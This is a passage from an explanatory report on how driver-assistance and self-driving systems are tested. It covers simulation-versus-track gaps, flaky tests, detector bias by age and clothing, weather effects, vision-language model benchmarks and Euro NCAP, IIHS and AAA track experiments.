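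The 2021 study also shows why the choice of measurement matters. During normal driving, the steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the two environments, but the car's position on the track differed, and the physical car took a less smooth path with more frequent corrections. Small errors and mechanical delays had changed what the car did. In a follow-up, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) found that tests on recorded images agreed better with driving tests when the comparison used images from just before a failure instead of an average over the whole drive.

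Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. They measured each network's uncertainty by how much its output varied when they ran it many times on the same image, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. Choosing the same number at random would have found about 12. The four missed failures were all cases where the car left the track and could not return.

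### From simulation to a full-size car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated cases on a test track in California with a full-size Lincoln sedan. The car ran Apollo, open-source self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and then continued.

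The researchers ran 1,294 versions of this scenario in simulation, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which can happen without a collision. About 2% of the runs were unsafe. The researchers then chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a moving dummy.

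| Result in simulation | Cases chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 8 track runs that repeated a simulated failure, 5 also failed, and of the 15 that repeated a simulated pass, 14 also passed. The other was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

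One false pass in 15 is a small rate, but it matters because the simulator marked nearly every case safe. If the track results applied to every simulated case, then out of 100 cases, the two marked unsafe would produce 1.25 unsafe track runs on average, and the 98 marked safe would produce about 6.5. Most of the unsafe runs would then come from cases the simulator had passed. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers deliberately chose several cases near the boundary and the only false pass was one of those.

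Part of the difference between the simulation and track results came from the physical test itself. The equipment could not start the pedestrian dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. In one case, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs that were meant to be identical. A single track run can therefore be an unreliable reference for judging a simulator.

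More runs would have helped, but it took about eight people half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, in which the software kept switching between giving way and going first, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. In the run with the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Planning was therefore the main problem on this car, whereas perception had been the main problem on the modular model car. The comparison is limited because the causes are the researchers' best guesses from recorded data, which they did not test with an ablation.

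These three experiments tested self-driving software rather than production driving assistants, using tasks that assistants also perform, such as keeping to a lane and responding to an obstacle or pedestrian. A carmaker's simulator, tuned to one car with years of test data, might be more accurate than the simulators used here. The results are still a reason to check its accuracy for each assistant and type of scenario.

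### Tests that change their result when repeated

Two runs can also differ because some simulated tests are flaky, a problem unrelated to the reality gap. A flaky test can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, although neither the scenario nor the software has changed.

Fremont and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they took the conditions recorded in each of four track runs and simulated them five times. Averaged over the whole path, the deviation between the real car's path and the simulated ones was 3.5 to 6.4 times the deviation among the simulated ones. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

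Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, examined how often this changes the result of a test. They repeated 6,158 simulated scenarios for Apollo, produced by eight test-generation methods. In 187 of them (3%), a collision disappeared or a new one appeared on repetition. Those 187 are a larger share of the scenarios in which a collision occurred. In one example, the car cut in front of another vehicle and hit it in 4 of 20 runs, but waited behind it in the other 16.

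The cause is the timing of messages between perception, prediction and planning, which run as separate programs. The planning program always produces the same output from the same input, but small differences in timing can change which message it receives first. The plan then changes slightly, and in a closed-loop test such changes can build up, so that a delay of a few milliseconds leads to a different manoeuvre.

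If a scenario leads to a crash in 20% of runs, a single test will miss the failure 80% of the time. A tester needs 14 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Flakiness can also be mistaken for a reality gap. Suppose the simulator is perfect, and the car crashes in 20% of runs both in simulation and on the track. One run in each will still give different results 32% of the time. *Mind the Gap!* ran each combination only once per environment, so chance may explain some of the disagreements it found, although chance alone would not favour worse results on the physical track.

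Companies also have this problem outside simulation. One system tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Finding the cause can require test teams, system owners and suppliers to work together, and the study's participants knew of no generally effective solution.

Huai and colleagues record the messages during a simulated run, reconstruct exactly what the planning program received, and feed it the same input again. This reproduced the faulty planning decisions behind all 658 collision failures that the scenario tests had revealed, in 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the full scenarios. The method helps engineers diagnose a failure they have already seen, but they still have to repeat the complete test to estimate how often it occurs.

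### Different simulators, different results

The choice of simulator can also change the result. In their survey, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite studies in which simulators gave results for the same driving assistant that differed from each other and from reality. Stocco and colleagues also cite work that found low agreement between two simulators, though without a physical test to show which was right. One simulator may model tyre grip more accurately while another produces more realistic camera images, so a test result depends on which of these matters more in the scenario.

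Trusting the results on which several simulators agree works only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each of two simulators gives the wrong result in 10% of scenarios and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1%. But if they use the same unrealistic model of rain, both could be wrong in the same 10%, and they would agree every time. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with physical tests.

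### What researchers and companies measure

The survey covers 235 studies from a search that returned 4,195 publications. About 76% of them try to reduce the reality gap, for example by making simulated images more realistic, while the other 24% only measure it. More than half of the studies (132) compare simulated results directly with real ones, but many of these comparisons concern a single component, such as whether a simulated lidar signal resembles a recorded one.

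A simulated sensor signal that resembles the real one is useful evidence only if it leads to the same driving behaviour. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues describe how a difference in the signal may change what the car does, which may then change the test result. A visible difference in an image can have no effect, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car is close to its braking threshold.

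To follow this chain, a study has to measure more than one link. The survey sorts the main measurements into four families: sensor signals, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 235 studies, only 61 report measurements from more than one family, only three cover all four, and only 34 report a safety outcome. Measuring several links does not prove that one caused the next, so experiments such as the ablation are valuable.

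The survey also shows that few of these studies tested complete assistance functions: 11 tested lane keeping or lane changing, 10 tested adaptive cruise control and six tested automatic emergency braking. Another 89 tested no driving function because the researchers were examining the simulator or other test equipment. These counts cover peer-reviewed research published since 2018, so they leave out anything carmakers have measured but not published.

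Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call for collections of paired tests that report all four combinations of results: passes in both environments, failures in both, false confidence and false alarms. The rate of agreement alone would not show which of the two errors a simulator makes. They also recommend separating routine scenarios from those near the boundary between pass and fail, because many easy passes can make a simulator look accurate.

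The interviews by Song and colleagues give some idea of what happens inside companies. Several participants described differences between simulated and real sensors, materials and reflections. Their accounts agree with the experiments, but Song and colleagues interviewed only nine people, recruited seven of them through existing contacts, and did not inspect the companies' test data.

One participant described a problem that the model-car comparison had deliberately excluded by running all the software on one desktop computer. Engineers often develop a neural network on powerful computers and then compress it to fit the processor in the car. The compressed version can respond more slowly or give different answers, so even a realistic simulation of the original network does not test the software in customers' cars. Companies try to catch such differences by testing the compressed network in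 simulation again, but the participants reported no established method for deciding when a simulated scenario is realistic enough.

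## Tests on recorded data: bad weather, unusual objects and different kinds of people

Recordings from real roads don't contain the artificial images that misled the end-to-end network on the model car. But they can only cover what somebody drove past, kept and labelled, so selection error becomes the main concern.

### How a detector gets its score

To test a pedestrian detector, people draw a box around every pedestrian in a set of images. The detector draws its own boxes and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers usually count a pedestrian as found if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover. Recall is the share of pedestrians found, and the miss rate is the share missed. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object.

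The results depend heavily on the confidence threshold below which the software discards a box. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that the ALFNet detector missed 7% of pedestrians with no threshold and 61% with a threshold of 0.75. Average precision avoids choosing a threshold by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Mean average precision averages this over classes such as "car" and "person". Both are convenient for comparing detectors, but as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, neither gives the miss rate at the threshold a car uses.

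Averages can also hide rare failures. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, 9,800 appear in daylight and 200 on wet streets at night. A detector that misses 5% in daylight and 60% at night misses 610 people, or 6.1%. After an update, it misses 4% in daylight and 90% at night. The total falls to 572, or 5.7%, so the overall score improves even though the detector misses more people on wet streets at night.

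Testers can report results for each subset separately, but they still need a suitable measure. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that the measures now used for such subsets prevent a realistic evaluation.

### What weather does to sensors

Fog droplets scatter light, so an object's contrast falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β describes how dense the fog is. If visibility means the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With 100 metres of visibility, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 22% of the original contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so only about 5% of the usual light returns from that distance, and droplets near the car cause false echoes. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet,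 and fog barely weakens them.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the windscreen distort the image; wet roads reflect lights | Drops cause false echoes; wet surfaces reflect pulses away | Heavy rain weakens the signal |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects; snow covers lane markings | Flakes cause false echoes | Wet snow or ice on the sensor cover can block the signal |
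| Glare | Bright areas saturate, hiding whatever is in them | Direct sunlight adds noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Images become noisy, or blurred by longer exposure | No effect, because lidar supplies its own light | No effect |

Radar can help when cameras fail, but it produces a much coarser picture, and a pedestrian reflects far less of its signal than a car does. *Safety2Drive* (2025) compared a camera detector with a lidar detector in simulated weather. Snow seriously affected the camera detector in every scenario, while its effect on the lidar detector varied between scenarios.

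### Detectors in recorded bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and then tested them in other conditions without further training. The table gives the average precision, from 0 to 1, of YOLO11m, the detector that scored best in clear weather.

| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in night images |
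|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,000 |
| Person | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 829 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 57 |
| Truck | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 22 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 2,908 |

All five detectors did worst at night, losing between 50% and 63% of their clear-weather score. For YOLO11m, buses and trucks account for 73% of that loss, although they make up fewer than 3% of the objects, because each class counts for a quarter of the mean. Average precision for people fell less, by about a third, but this result is based on more data. Recall for people fell from 55% to 36%.

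The two sets of images differed in more than weather. The clear ones came from BDD100K, an American collection, and the others from ACDC, a European one. Different streets, cameras and labelling habits could have hidden the effect of fog, where the mean score was slightly higher than in clear weather, or exaggerated the effect of darkness. Clear-weather images from the places where ACDC was filmed would have helped to separate the effects of weather from these other differences. Carmakers also have no reason to train only on clear days, so the drop in a production car should be smaller. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when a condition is missing from the training data.

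Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence matched how often their boxes were correct. For the three YOLO models, the average gap stayed below 3 percentage points in every condition, including night. But the calculation includes only the boxes a detector drew, so a detector that misses most pedestrians in the dark can still have accurate confidence scores.

### Artificial weather as a substitute

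Real images of bad weather are scarce. Foggy Driving, a test set cited in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, has only 101 images. Many researchers therefore add artificial fog, snow or blur to clear images, which also lets them compare the same scene with and without the disturbance.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how well artificial image corruptions predict real-world performance for models that assign every pixel to a class such as "road" or "person". They took models trained on the same street images and compared their scores under 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on ACDC's real images taken in bad weather and at night. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for night.

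The poor match for night is not surprising, because the researchers simulated it with a brightness change that makes images lighter. The fog result is harder to dismiss. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. Real fog hides distant objects more than close ones, but many artificial versions ignore distance. For example, *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) blends each image with a patchy white layer whose opacity does not depend on an object's distance.

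Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. Their overall result roughly supports that, but the correlation between artificial and real results would still be high even if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in artificial snow.

Artificial images can also cause errors unrelated to weather. *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images* (Amini and Nejati, 2024) tested four lane-keeping networks. Their average steering error was 0.245 on new images from the simulator that had supplied their training data and 0.522 on images from another simulator. A network that fails on an image with computer-generated rain may be reacting partly to the style of the image.

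### Rare objects and events

Researchers can build a test set of unusual events by searching very large amounts of ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, used rules and a language model to search driving logs for cases in 11 categories. These included closed roads at construction sites, cyclists losing control, and animals or furniture on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total, which is about three miles for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year.

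The dataset has 4,021 short segments, each with views from eight cameras. Many of the search rules use labels that Waymo's software generated automatically, so the dataset may be missing objects that the software failed to detect, which would be especially useful tests. The language model's search of the images may recover some of these cases.

Models receive the camera images and predict the car's path over the next five seconds. For each critical moment, human raters have already scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a safety violation and one for a fault such as unnecessary braking. A predicted path that stays close to a rated path receives that path's score. If it strays, it receives a lower score, but never below 4. The 2025 competition entries for which Xu and colleagues give details scored from about 7.5 to 8.0.

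An average of 8 is hard to interpret. A model could reach it by making small mistakes everywhere, or by matching a perfect path in two thirds of the cases and going badly wrong in the rest. Each failure would still earn 4 points, even if the model predicted a right turn where all the rated paths turn left. To judge safety, a tester would want to know how many predictions got the minimum score and what would have happened next.

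### Different kinds of people

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight research detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators had labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and one dataset also had labels for skin tone. The study left out people who were very small in the image or largely hidden. The table gives the average miss rates.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
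|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found clearly worse results for children. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors in the study, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults, a ratio of about five to one. CSP missed far more people overall, but its ratio was only 1.3 to one.

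Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they appear smaller in the image. If so, the gap may narrow as the car gets closer and the child appears larger. The danger would then be late detection, which still matters in the van scenario, where the assistant has about 0.65 seconds to spare on a dry road. The estimates for children are less precise than those for adults because the images contained 591 children, only about 70 of them photographed at night, compared with 19,524 adults.

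Men and women had almost the same miss rate by day, but at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. The average difference by skin tone was not significant by day or at night, although three detectors missed significantly more lighter-skinned people over all the images. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* reported a skin-tone gap of 7.52% from the first version of the study. The later version put it at 0.44 percentage points, while the age gap hardly changed.

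A pedestrian's posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears to a driver. They also missed more people whose legs were close together, as when standing still. Hiding the lower body caused more misses than hiding the head or upper body, so a pedestrian behind a parked car may be hard to detect even when their face is visible.

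The usual driving datasets can't be used to measure how often detectors miss people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the main datasets do not label mobility aids, and *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023) describes people who use them as highly underrepresented or absent. Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with such aids in a car park and trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of people. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 49.5%.

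Calling a person with a cane an ordinary pedestrian counts as an error, although a car would brake for both, so that figure does not mean that the detector overlooked half of the wheelchair users. The volunteers were graduate students who do not normally use these aids, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole. The study can be used to train and compare detectors, but it can't show how well a car would respond to a real wheelchair user at bumper height.

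All of these studies tested research models on single images. A production assistant may combine a camera with radar and follow a person over many frames, so its miss rates could be much lower, and nobody can infer them from these results. The studies also did not compare types of clothing, which testers can change on a track while keeping everything else the same.

### Whether vision-language models use the image

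The confident answers that vision-language models give without an image can also be correct, because many driving questions are easy to guess. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement in one dataset were "going straight". They rebalanced the questions to build a benchmark called DriveBench, and used it to test 12 models with clear images, with 15 types of image corruption and with no visual information.

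On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with the image and 59.5% with a black image instead. Random guessing would score about 33%, and humans with clear images scored 93.3%. The questions contained clues, such as which camera had captured the object and where it was in the picture. For example, a car in the front camera's view is probably going ahead.

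Other models did need the image. Without it, the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and LLaVA-NeXT fell from 55.0% to 34.5%. Scores on clear images alone would have made these models look about as good as GPT-4o. On questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o scored about 25% with or without the image. Random guessing would give the same score, so removing the image could hardly lower it.

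Tests of bad weather are hard to interpret because a model that ignores the image will be unaffected by fog, and its steady score can look like robustness. When Xie and colleagues corrupted the images, human accuracy fell sharply, but most models' scores barely changed. Some models could recognise the corruption when prompted. When the question mentioned that the image was dark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, and some models began to answer that they could not tell.

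These models are now old, and Mammen and colleagues tested five newer ones small enough to be considered for use in a car, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. On questions from French driving-theory tests, glare, fog, blur and partly covered lenses changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On questions that required finding and counting objects, glare lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and Alpamayo's from 50.0% to 45.1%. So at least some newer models use the image when the question requires it, and a test made up of theory questions could easily fail to show this.

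The models' confidence was less reliable in glare. The average gap between Qwen3.5's confidence and its accuracy on the object questions grew from 50 to 63 percentage points. An assistant that says the road is clear as confidently in blinding sunlight as in normal light gives the driver no reason to look more carefully. The benchmark does not measure how drivers respond to such answers, and a model's accuracy on written questions is only indirect evidence of how it would steer.

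### When a good open-loop score goes with bad driving

For models that output a path, testers often measure the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. But every new prediction starts from the human driver's position, so errors can't build up. A car pointed half a degree off course at 50 km/h drifts only 12 centimetres in one second, but more than a metre in ten seconds if the lane-keeping system doesn't correct the error. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests like this also can't measure how well a model recovers from such errors.

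The distance measure can also give good driving a poor score, such as when the model would have passed an obstacle safely on the right but the human passed it on the left. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recorded traffic does not react to the model, whereas closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a path into steering and braking.

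*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for models evaluated with both kinds of test. For seven of these models, it compared the distance error with the CARLA simulator's driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for collisions and other faults. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 metres, but the best driving score, 65.9.

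If the error were a good predictor of driving performance, the rank correlation would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but the values in their table give −0.14. Neither differs significantly from zero, though with only seven models even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected.

A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, replaces the distance to the human's path with a safety score:

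Score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N penalises collisions for which the car is at fault, and D penalises leaving the drivable area. Either can reduce the whole score to zero. T measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort and P measures progress. Across eight models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The small sample makes this estimate uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.98, but it is still much better than the correlation for the distance error.

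Not all of the remaining disagreements mean that the open-loop test missed dangerous driving. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in the simulator, even though it had the best collision score of the eight models. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its cautious driving, because the simulator deducts points for going too slowly. Progress correlated much more strongly with the driving score (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). Anyone assessing a driving assistant's safety should therefore look at collisions separately in closed-loop tests too.

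Collision scores can be misleading when they are measured against recorded traffic. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 versions of one driving model, saved at different points in training, and found that versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper's explanation is that real road users react to a car, while those in the open-loop test follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

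More difficult recordings may make open-loop tests more useful. On nuScenes, a popular dataset with mostly simple driving, a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration once matched the best open-loop results. In the more varied traffic of *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP, a similar network that also had no camera input, came last in both the open-loop and the closed-loop test. But the open-loop test still did not identify the best driver, because VAD had the smallest open-loop error while UniAD drove best in the closed-loop test.

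## Track tests that change one condition at a time

On a test track, a production car has to detect a pedestrian and brake, using the sensors and software its maker installed. Testers can repeat the run with one detail changed, such as the pedestrian's jacket. If the result changes consistently, the jacket is the likely cause.

### How a track run works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes the test procedure used by the American motoring association AAA. A soft adult dummy with moving legs stands on a flat, satellite-guided platform, which receives the car's position by radio and adjusts its movement to meet the car. The car approaches at 40 km/h. The dummy starts four metres from the middle of the car's path, reaches 5 km/h within the first metre and walks the other three at that speed. If nothing slows the car, the middle of its bumper hits the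 dummy. AAA's test driver holds the speed until the car gives a warning, then releases the accelerator within half a second and never touches the brake. Laboratories following Euro NCAP's procedures normally use robots to steer the car and control its speed.

AAA repeats any run in which the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy's by more than 0.4 km/h. A dummy that walks 0.4 km/h too fast goes 24 centimetres too far in the time it should take to walk the last three metres, which moves the point of impact by more than a tenth of the car's width. Two cars tested with different errors of this size would not face the same test. For the same reason, laboratories prefer flat, dry asphalt, correctly aligned wheels, freshly calibrated sensors and an empty background. These choices make the results easier to compare, but they also make the track less like a street.

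Results can still vary between runs. AAA drove a 2025 Chevrolet Malibu toward the dummy five times on an unlit track at night. The car stopped in time once and hit the dummy at 11, 21, 35 and 39 km/h in the other four runs. With results this variable, comparing one run with traffic cones to one without would show very little about the cones' effect.

Real crashes usually happen in more cluttered surroundings than test tracks. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues examined 140 crashes, mostly German and Swedish, in which a car and a pedestrian crossed paths. Posts, fences, bins or similar objects were present in 124 of them, and 99 had several posts on the pedestrian's side of the road. Something blocked the view in about half. In a separate set of 471 reconstructed crashes, pedestrians averaged about 7 km/h, compared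 with 5 km/h for AAA's dummy. Measurements at two Scandinavian crossings also showed people crossing diagonally and speeding up just before they stepped into the road.

The 140 crashes were not a random sample, and they don't show that posts cause crashes, since posts stand on most streets. A track test can help determine whether they do, because testers can add posts and change nothing else. The test measures how much the failure probability changes in one scenario, but not how often that scenario occurs on the road. A tester who finds that a car fails beside traffic cones still needs road data to learn how often cars meet pedestrians beside cones.

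### Euro NCAP's robustness experiments

While preparing its 2026 ratings, Euro NCAP investigated the robustness of existing assistants, meaning how steady their performance stays under small, realistic changes in conditions. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe experiments with four cars and two simple scenarios: an adult crossing from the far side of the road, and a stationary car directly ahead.

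| What the testers changed | Crossing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Road and roadside | Speed bump, cones, an object near the pedestrian's path | Speed bump, cones, a roadside object |
| Other road users | Parked car, stopped car facing the other way, cyclist partly hiding the pedestrian | Parked car, stationary cyclist, person jogging on the spot |
| The target itself | High-visibility jacket, dark dress, motionless legs, two people together | Target car turned by 45, 135 or 180 degrees |
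| The path of the tested car | Gentle weaving, about 0.2 or 0.4 metres | Gentle weaving |

For some cars, a parked vehicle on the near side, a few cones or a partly hidden pedestrian greatly reduced the braking response, even though the same cars scored well in the unchanged scenario. Small changes to the target's orientation also had disproportionately large effects on certain cars. The cones change neither the pedestrian's speed nor the road's grip, so an assistant that brakes well without them should have about as much time to brake with them.

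The experiments also covered wider ranges of speed and impact position, and most systems performed well until the situation left them much less time. One difficult case was a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction on the near side and would be hit a quarter of the way across the car's front instead of in the middle. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h, that change cuts the time between the pedestrian appearing and the impact by about 0.3 seconds, which is about half the margin the assistant had in the van example on a dry road. Palao and colleagues attribute the failures to late detection and late braking, since the systems were still switched on and working.

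A buyer could anticipate a decline in such cases. Palao and colleagues are more concerned that minor changes in the scene can greatly change the outcome in ways a driver cannot predict.

The testers graded each car only by whether its performance fell in none, fewer than half, more than half or all of the runs. They did not name the cars or report the number of runs or the impact speeds. The experiments show that such sudden drops occur in cars on the market, but four cars are too few to show how common they are. Lane support was generally stable when the testers made small changes to the car's path or the shape of the lane. It had more trouble when they moved the point of impact with an oncoming or overtaking vehicle, because it then had to recognise that vehicle from farther away.

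It is still unclear which kind of variation matters most. Palao and colleagues report that changes affecting decision and control, especially to the target's speed, direction or starting position, caused larger drops more often than changes affecting perception. They cite Petersson and colleagues for this, but that paper omits their project's track tests of three systems. Vinnova's summary of the project, *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, states that changes to the environment affected its pedestrian scenarios most. The two statements may rest on different sets of variations, and Palao and colleagues consider it too early for firm conclusions.

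*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a companion experiment by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, tested the sensors alone. The team fitted a production camera and radar to a saloon car, drove it towards target cars and compared the positions the sensors reported with satellite measurements accurate to 2 centimetres. At night the camera detected the target much less often and misjudged its distance and speed. When the target stood at an angle, the camera missed it more often beyond 100 metres and made larger distance errors at closer range. Neither change affected the radar much, except that its estimate of the angled car's sideways position shifted.

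Clutter made little difference to either sensor. If the same is true of the sensors in the four complete cars, those cars' trouble with cones and parked vehicles probably arises in later processing, where the software determines which objects matter and when to brake. This explanation is a guess, because Perez and colleagues used target cars, while the examples of clutter that Palao and colleagues describe come mainly from scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists.

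Perez and colleagues chose not to vary the targets' appearance. Manufacturers train their sensors' software on real people and cars, and the standard targets have carefully chosen reflective properties so that the software recognizes them as people and cars. The software may not recognize a dummy in different clothes as a person, even if it would recognize a real person in the same clothes. A failure could therefore be caused by the dummy rather than the driving assistant. This objection applies to any track test of clothing.

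### Reflective clothing

The most detailed of these tests comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing at night. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Human drivers recognise the strips as a walking person when they move. The researchers left the crossing unlit or used light towers to light it to 10 lux or to 20 lux, the average that the American highway authority recommends.

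The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. The Subaru Forester hit it in one of 53. The next table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed before impact, on average, when using low-beam headlights.

| Car and lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
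| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, unlit | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

At 20 lux, the Mazda lost 84% of its speed before reaching a dummy in plain black but did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips over the same clothing. The Honda did not brake for any of the outfits on the unlit crossing, so those runs can't show whether reflective clothing made its braking worse. The jacket helped the Mazda in weak light but stopped the Honda from responding under the street lighting.

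Each figure combines at most six runs, so smaller differences may be due to chance. That could be why the Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. The collision rates reflect this particular mix of outfits and lighting, so they aren't estimates of how often the cars hit people at night.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of as one human form. They could not test this, and they left open whether strips on the bright fluorescent material road workers wear would cause the same problem.

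According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda CR-V had already earned an "advanced" rating for night-time pedestrian braking, and the Forester "superior", the top grade, in tests with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. The Forester also did better in the clothing experiment, so a buyer could have used the ratings to pick the better of the two cars. But the buyer could not have learned from the CR-V's rating that a reflective jacket could stop it from braking.

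AAA's 2025 tests partly answer the question about work clothing, because the dummy wore a fluorescent shirt and trousers that met the strictest American standard for high-visibility clothing. The table shows the number of runs in which each car avoided the dummy. The 2019 column comes from AAA's earlier night test of the same four models.

| Car | Night 2019, ordinary clothes | Night 2025, ordinary clothes | Night 2025, high-visibility | Day 2025, ordinary clothes |
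|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

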